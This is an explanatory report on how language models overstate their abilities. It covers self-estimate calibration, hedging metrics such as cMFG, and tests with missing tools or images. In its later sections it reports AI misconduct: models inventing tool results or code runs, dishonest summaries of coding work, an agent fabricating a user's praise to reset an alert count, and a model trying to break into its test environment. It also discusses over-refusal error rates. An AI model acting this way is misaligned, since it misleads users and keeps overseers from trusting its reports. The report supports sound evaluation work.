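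After reviewing the patches, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate, when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77%, when its true rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61%, when its true rate was 27%. Gemini's estimates before the attempts had averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from task to task.

Estimates of success mostly fell during the attempt. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its true success rate. The estimates fell by similar amounts whether or not the attempt eventually succeeded, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure. Stopping every attempt the model doubted would have ended some that would have succeeded.

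Kaddour and colleagues' scores for three kinds of estimate were:

| Model | AUROC: before / after / after looking for bugs | ECE: before / after / after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.24 |

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt, when they had less information, than after an ordinary review. The differences are not statistically significant. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 0.64 runs from 0.49 to 0.78.

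The researchers suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair required the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

This probably doesn't apply to every kind of work. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on difficult research questions, most of which required searching the web for obscure facts. Confidence at the final step separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals tested averaged above 0.60. The models often switched from one line of search to another, so their confidence halfway through could concern one they later dropped.

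The type of task may explain why Li and colleagues found final estimates so much more informative. For example, an agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador can check a candidate against each clue in the question, but a software patch can look right and still fail a test that the reviewer hasn't seen. Li's agents could also see their whole search when they judged their work, whereas Kaddour's reviewers saw only the result.

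People usually judge their performance more realistically after a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on tasks such as answering trivia and identifying sketches, and then to estimate how well they had done. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. In Cash's example, someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically guess 16 afterwards. The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident.

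In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. But Barkan and colleagues summarise the same study as finding that the models' predictions were typically at least as accurate as people's. An estimate of a total score can be used to measure overconfidence but not discrimination, because it doesn't show which sketches the model predicts it will get wrong.

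### Asking the model to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to look for problems in a patch before estimating the probability that it was correct, rather than just asking whether it was correct. One patch that failed had received an 85% chance in an ordinary review because it was small and resembled existing code. The review that looked for problems gave it 25%, because another part of the program would leave out the new information.

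ECE improved for all three models, but they were all overconfident, so anything that lowered their confidence would have improved it, even without giving them new information about the patches.

That seems to be what happened with GPT-5.2-Codex. Its estimates fell by about the same amount on patches that worked (11 points) as on patches that failed (12 points), and its AUROC didn't improve. Applying a standard statistical correction to GPT's ordinary estimates gave a far lower ECE, 0.01. That near-perfect figure doesn't mean the estimates had become informative. Because they barely distinguished successes from failures, the correction would move most of them close to the overall success rate of 35%.

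For the other two models, the search for bugs may have added information. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. But these differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The search also cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review. Anyone testing a prompt like this should report the change on successes and failures separately, because a lower ECE alone doesn't justify the extra cost.

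Another approach is to hide from the model that the work is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as theirs than in one presented as the user's. Confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model.

This kind of favouritism doesn't explain Kaddour and colleagues' results. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also favoured GPT's patches, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT solved more of the full set of tasks, so both models may have recognised better work. All four averages were still too high.

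### Results since the middle of 2026

Newer models have also been overconfident. In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues asked three models to estimate their success before they attempted tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models at this work, was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. All three lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

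*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) supports two of the earlier results. Agents that predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks were overconfident on average, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The smallest model was again the most overconfident.

Discrimination varies much more between models. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that judged their own progress while carrying out physical or simulated actions. The AUROC of their confidence in those judgments ranged from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.93. Results for one model therefore don't reliably predict results for another, so a developer has to repeat the measurement for each model it releases.

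The contract game suggested that some models learn from their failures. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) applied this idea more systematically. Researchers gave a model graded records of its past attempts, asked it to name any recurring failure, and then had it state its confidence again. When agents then declined the 10% of tasks they were least confident about, the success rate on the remaining tasks rose by up to 8.7 points.

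Kaddour and colleagues' results on estimates made before the attempt and on searching for bugs still seem to be supported only by their own 100 tasks. Li and colleagues' study is relevant to estimates made partway through and at the end, but it used a different kind of work and didn't include a search for bugs.

### What a stated probability shows about self-knowledge

A model can predict its success fairly well without any special access to its own abilities. If it rates every long legal contract as hard and every short one as easy, it will often be right, but so would anyone else who used that rule. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, might partly measure how hard a question is in general. They compared two models of similar ability and found each somewhat better at predicting whether its own answers would be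 correct than whether the other's would, so their predictors had learned at least a little about the particular model.

In one example from Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, each estimated an 88% chance of completing the same programming task. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%) and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The estimate was reasonable for GLM-5.2, but Qwen3.5-9B's estimate seems to have been based on the task without accounting for the model's own limits.

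Moran and Whiting looked for self-knowledge by comparing 20 models on six benchmarks. They tested whether a model that said it could solve a problem was more likely to solve it than a model that said it couldn't. On general-knowledge questions, the link between confidence and success was barely above zero, and it disappeared when they compared models of similar overall accuracy. They also chose seven pairings of a model with a benchmark and compared the model's own predictions with the average opinion of all the models. The average was the better predictor in six.

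The main exception was mathematics, where Moran and Whiting traced the apparent self-knowledge to reasoning models that solved the problems while predicting whether they would succeed. Moran and Whiting asked only for a yes or no, so they could have missed knowledge that would show up only in graded predictions, such as 60% for one problem and 80% for another. But *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result with graded predictions. After training on past answers, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B itself at predicting whether Llama3-70B would be right.

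Hathidara separates a model's ability to recognise that a task is hard from its ability to recognise that its current attempt is going badly. An ordinary AUROC combines the two. To measure the second ability, a researcher compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which keeps the difficulty constant. In the contract example, the researcher would have the model review each contract several times and check whether it gave lower estimates to the reviews that missed something. An illustrator who has already chosen the model and the contract most needs to know whether the current review is going badly.

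A model that estimates its success poorly may still have the relevant information. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicted agents' success better from the models' internal activity than from the probabilities of the words they produced. The internal signals gave the best results in all nine combinations of model and task. Moran and Whiting found something similar in models' written reasoning. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple program that counted features such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted success better than the model's final yes-or-no answer.

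General statements of humility are harder to assess. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, often says it can't introspect reliably. The evidence on self-estimates somewhat supports that caution, but the statement gives no probability of success on any particular task, so nobody can score it.

For many purposes, a user can rely on well-calibrated estimates even if the model judges only the difficulty of the task. But such estimates can mislead when ability depends on something specific to one model or product. For example, almost any phone can time a run, so a model judging by general difficulty would wrongly give a high estimate for a voice assistant with no timer.

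## How to calculate the size of an overclaim

Once an evaluator has measured conveyed confidence, the self-estimate and the success rate on the same tasks, the size of the overclaim is the conveyed confidence minus the success rate. Suppose a model reviews contracts. Readers expect it to catch every harmful term in 85% of them, its average self-estimate is 70%, and it succeeds in 55%. It overclaims by 30 percentage points.

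The self-estimate splits those 30 points in two:

conveyed confidence − success rate = (conveyed confidence − self-estimate) + (self-estimate − success rate)

0.85 − 0.55 = (0.85 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.55)

The expression gap is conveyed confidence minus the self-estimate. It is positive when replies make readers more confident than the model's own estimate justifies. The self-knowledge gap is the self-estimate minus the success rate, which is the model's mean overconfidence. In this example, each gap is 15 points.

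This equation is an accounting identity, not an established metric. The self-estimate cancels out, so the equation holds for any three numbers, even badly measured ones. It is useful because the two gaps need different remedies.

### Correcting one gap at a time

If the developer rewords the reviews so that readers expect 70%, half of the overclaim disappears. The other half remains because the model's self-estimates are still too high. To remove it, the developer has to make the self-estimates more accurate and reword the reviews to match, or make the model better at reviewing contracts.

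The gaps can also have opposite signs. In these invented results, the second model hedges so heavily that readers expect much less than the model's own estimate:

| Model | Conveyed confidence | Self-estimate | Success rate | Expression gap | Self-knowledge gap | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 85% | 70% | 55% | +15 | +15 | +30 |
| Heavy hedger | 60% | 80% | 60% | −20 | +20 | 0 |
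| Heavy hedger, reworded | 80% | 80% | 60% | 0 | +20 | +20 |

An evaluator who looked only at the last column would pass the heavy hedger, although it has two 20-point faults, which cancel out. Correcting just one makes the result worse. If the developer makes the wording match the self-estimate, readers will expect too much. If the developer instead lowers the self-estimate to 60% but the model still sounds 20 points less sure than its estimate, readers will expect 40%, and the model will underclaim.

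Averaging over different tasks can hide faults in the same way. If readers expect a 75% success rate on every contract, and the model succeeds on 95% of short contracts and 55% of long ones, the average overclaim across an equal mix is zero. The overclaim therefore has to be calculated separately for each kind of task.

The evaluator should ask for the self-estimate in a separate copy of the conversation, so that it can't influence the review. With 100 contracts, a success rate of 55% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a self-knowledge gap of 15 points could really be anywhere from 5 to 25. The expression gap doesn't depend on the grades, so an evaluator can measure it before a solicitor has looked at any contracts.

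### Measuring expression without human readers

Recruiting readers is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another model to judge how confident a reply sounds. The usual method comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). Yona and colleagues asked GPT and Gemini models factual questions and took two measurements of each assertion in the replies.

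Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the assertion, going only by the reply. A judge model, in this case Gemini Ultra, estimated it. Intrinsic confidence is how consistently the model gives the same answer. The researchers asked each question 20 more times, and the judge counted the answers that contradicted the original:

intrinsic confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ 20)

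Suppose a model says that an actor is 54, and eight of its 20 further answers give a different age, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. A judge might give "He's 54" a decisiveness of 1 and "He's probably 54" a decisiveness of 0.7. The faithfulness of a reply is 1 minus the absolute difference between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, averaged over its assertions. "He's 54" therefore scores 0.6, and "He's probably 54" scores 0.9.

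If these scores were simply averaged, a model that is usually confident could score well by never hedging. The researchers therefore sorted replies into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, averaged the scores within each band, and then averaged the ten results. They called the final figure conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that is always fully decisive has a faithfulness equal to its intrinsic confidence, which runs from near 0 in the lowest band to near 1 in the highest, so its cMFG is 0.5.

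When asked ordinary questions, every model scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because none hedged. Asking the models to hedge raised the best score to 0.70, but their hedges were only weakly related to their intrinsic confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts current models at about 0.5 to 0.7, and describes 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is independent of its confidence.

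### What a score of 0.7 can hide

That description of 0.5 is right for a model that never hedges, but not for every kind of uninformative wording. Suppose a model's decisiveness is always *d*, whatever its intrinsic confidence *v*. Averaging evenly over all values of *v* gives:

cMFG = 1 − ∫₀¹ |*d* − *v*| d*v* = 1 − ½[*d*² + (1 − *d*)²]

The score is 0.5 when *d* is 1, 0.71 when *d* is 0.7, and 0.75 when *d* is 0.5. A model that put "probably" in front of every answer would therefore score slightly above the range for current models, although its hedges wouldn't help users decide which answers to check. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could just mean that a model hedges more, so an evaluator should also report the correlation between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, which constant hedging can't improve.

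cMFG also doesn't show whether a model hedges too much or too little, because faithfulness uses absolute differences. To estimate the expression gap, an evaluator has to subtract intrinsic confidence from decisiveness and keep the sign.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) explains another problem, which arises when a model's confidence stays within a narrow range. If intrinsic confidence never falls below 0.6, six of the ten bands are empty, and counting them as zero would give a perfectly faithful model a score of 0.4. The paper uses a revised score, cMFG*, which averages only over the range of confidence that the model shows.

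The revision removes that penalty but changes the baseline. A model that is always decisive, with confidence spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, would score 0.8. In Gani and colleagues' results on competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average decisiveness of 0.97 and a cMFG* of at least 0.90. It may have scored well simply because it was usually confident and almost always sounded confident. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and 0.5 isn't a fixed baseline for the revision.

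### MetaFaith and its prompting remedy

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of cMFG, comparing 16 models on ten datasets. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. *MetaFaith* also tested four simple instructions, such as asking the model to hedge when unsure. With the best prompt for each dataset, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation across datasets between the model's average decisiveness and its average confidence was below 0.25.

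The remedy, also called MetaFaith, is a system instruction that a developer adds before the user's message. The most successful version tells the model that it is highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 variants, and all worked about equally well. Average scores rose by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction. In 83% of comparisons, human annotators preferred the resulting replies to those from a simple request for hedging.

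To find out which part of the instruction raised the score, Liu and colleagues removed the statement about self-awareness and kept the examples of hedges. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, 0.68 to 0.69 with the examples alone and 0.75 with the full instruction. The examples therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. A model that sounded half-sure about everything would also score 0.75, so the score alone doesn't show that the instruction made GPT-4o-mini hedge the answers it was unsure of.

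The researchers also tested methods meant to make a model's confidence match its accuracy, and found that two of them made the wording much less faithful. On PopQA, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one and 0.21 with the other. They concluded that improving one kind of calibration can harm the other. This supports treating expression and self-knowledge separately, but the scores are suspiciously low. Even the worst possible wording, fully decisive at low confidence and fully hesitant at high confidence, would score about 0.25 if each answer made one assertion and every confidence band contained answers. Something besides the wording, perhaps empty bands, probably contributed to the fall.

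Later tests of the instruction have been less encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average cMFG* from 0.60 to 0.67 but lowered its accuracy from 31% to 28%. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. Even with the instruction, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, though all three are now behind the newest models.

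Gani and colleagues found that prompting reasoning models to fix the expression gap led to almost no improvement in faithfulness, but often improved their answers. DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 63% to 77%, while its faithfulness hardly changed. In the two-part sum, the prompt raised the success rate instead of fixing the expression gap.

### Whether hedging words have stable meanings

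A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If "perhaps" always accompanied answers that the model repeats 90% of the time, a regular user could learn what the word meant, or a program could translate it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets.

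They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence, then averaged the intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing each hedge that appeared at least ten times. For example, if "I think" appeared in five sentences with a confidence of 0.6 and five with a confidence of 0.8, its value would be 0.7. They used the values from one set of questions to predict the model's confidence when the same hedges appeared in another set.

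The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average within a dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned what its "probably" meant in one subject would often misread it in another. For several models, the value of a hedge tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, which suggests that a hedge's meaning shifts with the difficulty of the questions.

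The hedges also had very similar values. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of the values in each dataset by their mean, and the result averaged 0.16 for GPT-5. If the mean were 0.75, its hedges would typically be within about 0.12 of that.

For most models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains, so a reader can infer little from the difference between "likely" and "I think". The models' rankings of hedges seemed consistent between datasets when unhedged sentences were included as a category. Without that category, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was an exception.

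Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style instruction on four models, and the values of the hedges moved closer together in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This strengthens the suspicion that the instruction raises cMFG partly by making models sound moderately unsure more often, without making their choice of words more informative.

### A calculation with real figures

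Gani and colleagues report decisiveness, intrinsic confidence and accuracy for the same models and questions. They didn't combine the three, but subtraction gives a rough version of both gaps:

| Model and test | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Accuracy | Expression gap | Self-knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, competition mathematics | 0.834 | 0.734 | 0.628 | +0.100 | +0.106 |
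| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.680 | 0.653 | 0.063 | +0.027 | +0.590 |
| QwQ-32B, multi-step reasoning | 0.541 | 0.806 | 0.653 | −0.265 | +0.153 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B got only 6% of the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam right. Nearly all of its overclaim is a self-knowledge gap, so matching its wording to its intrinsic confidence would hardly reduce it. QwQ-32B resembles the invented heavy hedger. Its tentative wording more than offset its excess confidence, so it underclaimed by about 11 points overall.

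These figures are only illustrative. Decisiveness and intrinsic confidence are averages over the steps of the model's written reasoning, whereas accuracy is for the final answer. A user who reads only the answer might get a different impression.

The expression gap also depends on how confidence is measured. The table uses repeated sampling, restarting the model from each step of its reasoning. Gani and colleagues also estimated confidence from the probabilities of the words the model could have written next. On competition mathematics, that estimate for DeepSeek-R1-8B was 0.909, which changes the expression gap from +0.100 to −0.075. An evaluator who relies on a single method could recommend the wrong correction, because the positive gap suggests that the model should hedge more and the negative gap suggests that it should hedge less.

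### Judges, repeated mistakes and abilities

A judge model's scores only partly match how people read a reply. In MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.67 between the judge's scores and human ratings of hedges. The newer judge that Gani and colleagues used reached 0.88 on short answers but only 0.63 on longer texts. These tests compare ratings of wording only, but users also respond to a voice, a table of ticks or their past experience of the product. When Warren and colleagues showed people a single reply, even an explicit label of low confidence barely changed their ratings. A judge that lowers its score sharply for each "probably" may therefore underestimate how much confidence the reply conveys.

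Judges can also misread refusals. Gani and colleagues instruct the judge to give the highest decisiveness score to a reply that avoids the question, and to score "not enough information" as 1. That may be sensible for measuring how firmly a sentence is phrased. But an evaluator looking for underclaiming would wrongly conclude that a model that declined a task had expressed complete confidence in its ability to do it.

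Intrinsic confidence has a different weakness. It is high whenever a model consistently gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the model reviews the illustrator's contract 20 times and misses the copyright clause every time, its intrinsic confidence in "Standard terms throughout" is 1. Confident wording would then be perfectly faithful, but she would still lose the rights to her sketches. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge can correct them. They argue that faithful wording is still worth having, because a model can match its words to its own consistency without being able to tell which of its answers are true. But a consistent review is valuable to the illustrator only if consistent answers are more likely to be right.

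They also limit their argument mainly to short factual questions that a model answers without tools. Most of the evidence on cMFG concerns answers to questions, and the method is poorly suited to measuring implied abilities. "Sleep well!" contains no factual assertion for a judge to score. An evaluator could supply the implied assertion, "I will wake you at four", and ask the model for the alarm 20 more times. If the model accepted every time, its intrinsic confidence would be 1, even though it had no alarm.

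For abilities, a model's stated self-estimate is more useful than its consistency across repeated samples. Suppose two assistants with no alarm both reply "Sleep well!", and their users think they have a 95% chance of being woken. In a separate copy of each conversation, the evaluator asks the assistant how likely it is to wake the user. One answers 5%, so 90 points of its 95-point overclaim are an expression gap, and its developer needs to get that estimate into the reply. The other answers 90%, so 90 points are a self-knowledge gap, and its developer should first check whether the model's input lists its tools correctly. Repeated sampling would have given both assistants the same score.

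## How to test requests the model cannot carry out

If a model cannot complete a task, any confidence its reply conveys is an overclaim. An evaluator can test for this by taking a request the model normally handles, removing something the task needs, and checking whether the reply mentions the problem. This mostly measures how readily the model attempts a task, and nobody has to grade the quality of the work.

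### Removing one thing

The evaluator first finds a request that the model completes reliably, then removes one thing the request depends on without changing the wording. For a question about a photograph, the evaluator deletes the photograph but keeps the phrase "in the attached photo". For a request that needs a tool, the evaluator either removes the tool from the model's list or keeps it there and makes it return an error. Removing the tool is probably the harder test because the model has to detect that the tool is missing, whereas an error message appears in its input.

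To test how a model responds when it has no clock, the evaluator asks it to time something, as Husk did. The evaluator can also test how a model responds when it cannot act after its reply ends, by asking for something that could happen only then, such as sending a file tomorrow morning.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up tonight's last ferry, and the evaluator has disabled its search tool. There are four main kinds of reply:

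| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain admission | "My search isn't working, so I can't check tonight's ferries." |
| Partial attempt with the gap stated | "My search isn't working. The last boat used to leave at 18:10, but check before you go." |
| Silent substitute | "The last ferry is at 18:10." |
| Invented result | "I've just checked the operator's site, and the 18:10 is running on time." |

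The first two replies are honest, and the second is often more useful. The silent substitute comes from an old timetable in the model's training data, but the user will assume that the assistant looked up tonight's times. The invented result also makes a false claim about what the assistant did. Raters need the log of tool calls as well as the text to classify replies reliably.

The evaluator also has to make sure the task is impossible. A model may answer a question about a missing chart by guessing, or because it saw the chart in training. The evaluator can mostly prevent this by asking about unpublished material where the answer is hard to guess, such as the total on a new receipt for £43.17.

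An agent may also find a way round the obstacle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes computer tasks that began at a login screen, with no password supplied. Every production Claude model tried to guess the login in every attempt. In about 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways to break into the test environment. An agent that gets in this way could truthfully report that it finished the task, so tests of agents need a fifth category for getting round an obstacle without permission.

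### Adding a request the model can carry out

A model that answered "I can't do that" to everything would get a perfect score on impossible requests, so the evaluator also sends each request with whatever was missing supplied. If *a* is the share of impossible requests that the model admits it can't do, and *b* is the share of possible requests that it wrongly declines, a simple score is *a* − *b*. A model that always declines scores 0 (1 − 1), as does one that never declines (0 − 0). A model that admits it can't do 90% of the impossible requests and declines 15% of the possible ones scores 0.75.

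That score gives both errors equal weight, but in ordinary use most requests are possible. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 are impossible. The model with a score of 0.75 would decline 18 of those 20, but also 147 of the other 980. Nearly nine in ten of its refusals would be mistaken, and users would soon learn to ignore them. Researchers should therefore report the two error rates separately, along with an estimate of how often users ask for something impossible.

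### Missing images and broken tools

The best-known results of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with an older model, o3. In one test, OpenAI removed every image from a benchmark of questions about charts. In another, it asked the models to answer questions using broken web-browsing tools. In a third, it gave them coding tasks that were impossible for reasons such as no network access, missing hardware or far too much work. OpenAI measured the share of replies that a classifier labelled deceptive.

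It also used AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. For that test, the figures below are the share of such questions on which the model failed to abstain:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 64% |
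| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs, broken tools and impossible coding jobs, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The three large improvements are therefore on the kinds of task it had practised. The small one is on the outside benchmark, which suggests that the habit of admitting a problem carried over only partly, though the comparison is rough because failing to abstain isn't the same as deceiving. A model that declined everything would also get a perfect score on all four measures.

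*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more than missing tools. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason made abstention worse by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science, where that training usually helps most. But nobody can answer a question that rests on a false premise, so declining one reveals little about whether a model can recognise its own limits. The missing-image test comes closer to measuring this, because a model that had the image could answer.

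Anthropic runs a similar pair of tests, one with prompts that request an unavailable tool and one with prompts that refer to missing context. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, scored 89.5% on the unavailable-tool prompts, so it presumably acted as if it had the tool in about one of every ten. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, was less likely than previous models to invent inputs.

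### Agents with an essential tool removed

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed independent test in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* They ran three strong models on existing agent benchmarks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and then removed those tools. For instance, a task that involved paying a bill might lose the payment tool but keep the one for checking a balance.

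This produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and judged 94.7% of them impossible, so even a perfect model would have reason to attempt about one task in 20.

The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best but still carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, averaged over the four source benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, carried on with 73.9%. On the original tasks, with every tool in place, all nine models had average success rates between 50% and 60%. An ordinary benchmark would therefore have shown little difference between the models, even though some carried on with impossible tasks about three times as often as others.

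The hardest set came from a customer service benchmark for shops and airlines, where an agent deals with a customer over several turns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 99.1% of those tasks and GPT-5.5 with 35.5%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that longer chains of steps make an impossible step harder to notice.

These rates probably overstate overclaiming because the test has only two outcomes, and any reply without a clear refusal counts as carrying on. In one example, the largest Qwen model suggested outside services the user could try. This counted as a failure, although most users would realise that the model couldn't do the job itself. The largest Llama model often offered partial answers or conditional suggestions. If raters used the four categories, some of these replies would count as partial attempts with the gap stated.

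The researchers examined 100 cases in which a model appeared to have completed an impossible task. In 91 of them, the model had written a final answer without calling any of the required tools. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks.

That is plausible, but their table doesn't support it. For every model, the number of impossible tasks listed as "correctly completed" equals the number it attempted, as calculated from the rates above. For Qwen3.5-9B, both are 678. The table therefore seems to count every attempt, whether or not it was correct.

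Having one model plan the task and another carry out the plan helped. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but with only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. A planner has to work out which tools a task needs before the other model uses any, so it is more likely to notice that one is missing. But a planner that always stopped would score 0%, so a developer who adopts this design should check that it still completes the original tasks.

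### Reports of work that didn't happen

Besides accepting impossible tasks, an agent can accept a possible one, skip part of it, and report that it did everything. An agent that reports "I ran the tests and fixed the bug" is claiming both an action and a result. The log shows whether it ran the tests. A false claim that the bug is fixed may be an honest mistake, like the overconfident patch reviews that Kaddour and colleagues measured.

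In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of o3 often described running Python code although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, the model gave a very large number and claimed to have used code to confirm that it was prime. The number was not prime, and when challenged, the model blamed a copying error. In other conversations, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

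An evaluator can test for false reports by disabling the command that runs a program's tests, asking an agent to fix the program, and requesting a summary at the end. Raters then compare each action claimed in the summary with the log. In the matched version, the command works, so "I ran the tests" can be true. It is also worth including jobs with a tedious step that the agent could do but might skip, such as reading 200 customer comments one by one.

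Anthropic used an automated classifier to flag training episodes in which Mythos 5.1's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On a set of tasks shared by several models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, 0.46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 0.59% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The rates for other recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

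Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed Anthropic's June system card, reports that in a dedicated test, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's rate was about 140 times its rate in training, presumably because the test concentrated on situations where an honest summary would have been awkward, and most training episodes did not involve such situations. Figures such as 0.18% or 65.2% are therefore useful for comparing models on the same test, but they don't predict how often users will receive a false report.

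To estimate how often models deceive users in ordinary use, OpenAI had a monitor read the models' written reasoning in conversations representative of real traffic. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate internal dataset, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. If both percentages held for real traffic, the true rate for GPT-5 would be 2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or about 2.0%. But if deception was more common in the internal dataset than in real traffic, a larger share of the flags on real traffic would be false alarms, and the true rate would be lower.

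These totals also include behaviour unrelated to ability. In the one category where GPT-5 did worse than o3, it omitted citations that its instructions required, often because it had no relevant sources. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking adds unnecessary requests for confirmation to the list of deceptive behaviours. The figures for each category are therefore a better measure of overclaiming than the total.

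Models can also falsely report what other people have done. During Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1, one instance had to count consecutive alerts that had received no human response. It reported that a user had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the count to zero. It had invented both the message and the user's name. Anthropic found such erratic behaviour in fewer than 0.001% of monitored completions, but a person relying on that count would have believed that somebody was responding to the alerts.

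### Telling the model what it lacks

The simplest remedy is an accurate list of tools and limits in the model's instructions. This takes very little effort, and the application can generate the tool list from whatever is connected to keep it current. But with only a list of tools, the model has to infer which abilities are missing. For a voice assistant, it would help to state the missing abilities that users are most likely to expect, for instance "You can't run timers, set alarms or do anything after your reply ends."

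The evidence that models act on such lists is mixed. The agents in Cheng and colleagues' experiment had a fixed set of tools and an explicit instruction to check whether the task was feasible, but most still attempted more than 40% of the impossible tasks. A tool list alone isn't enough, at least for those models. The experiment didn't include a statement of what was missing.

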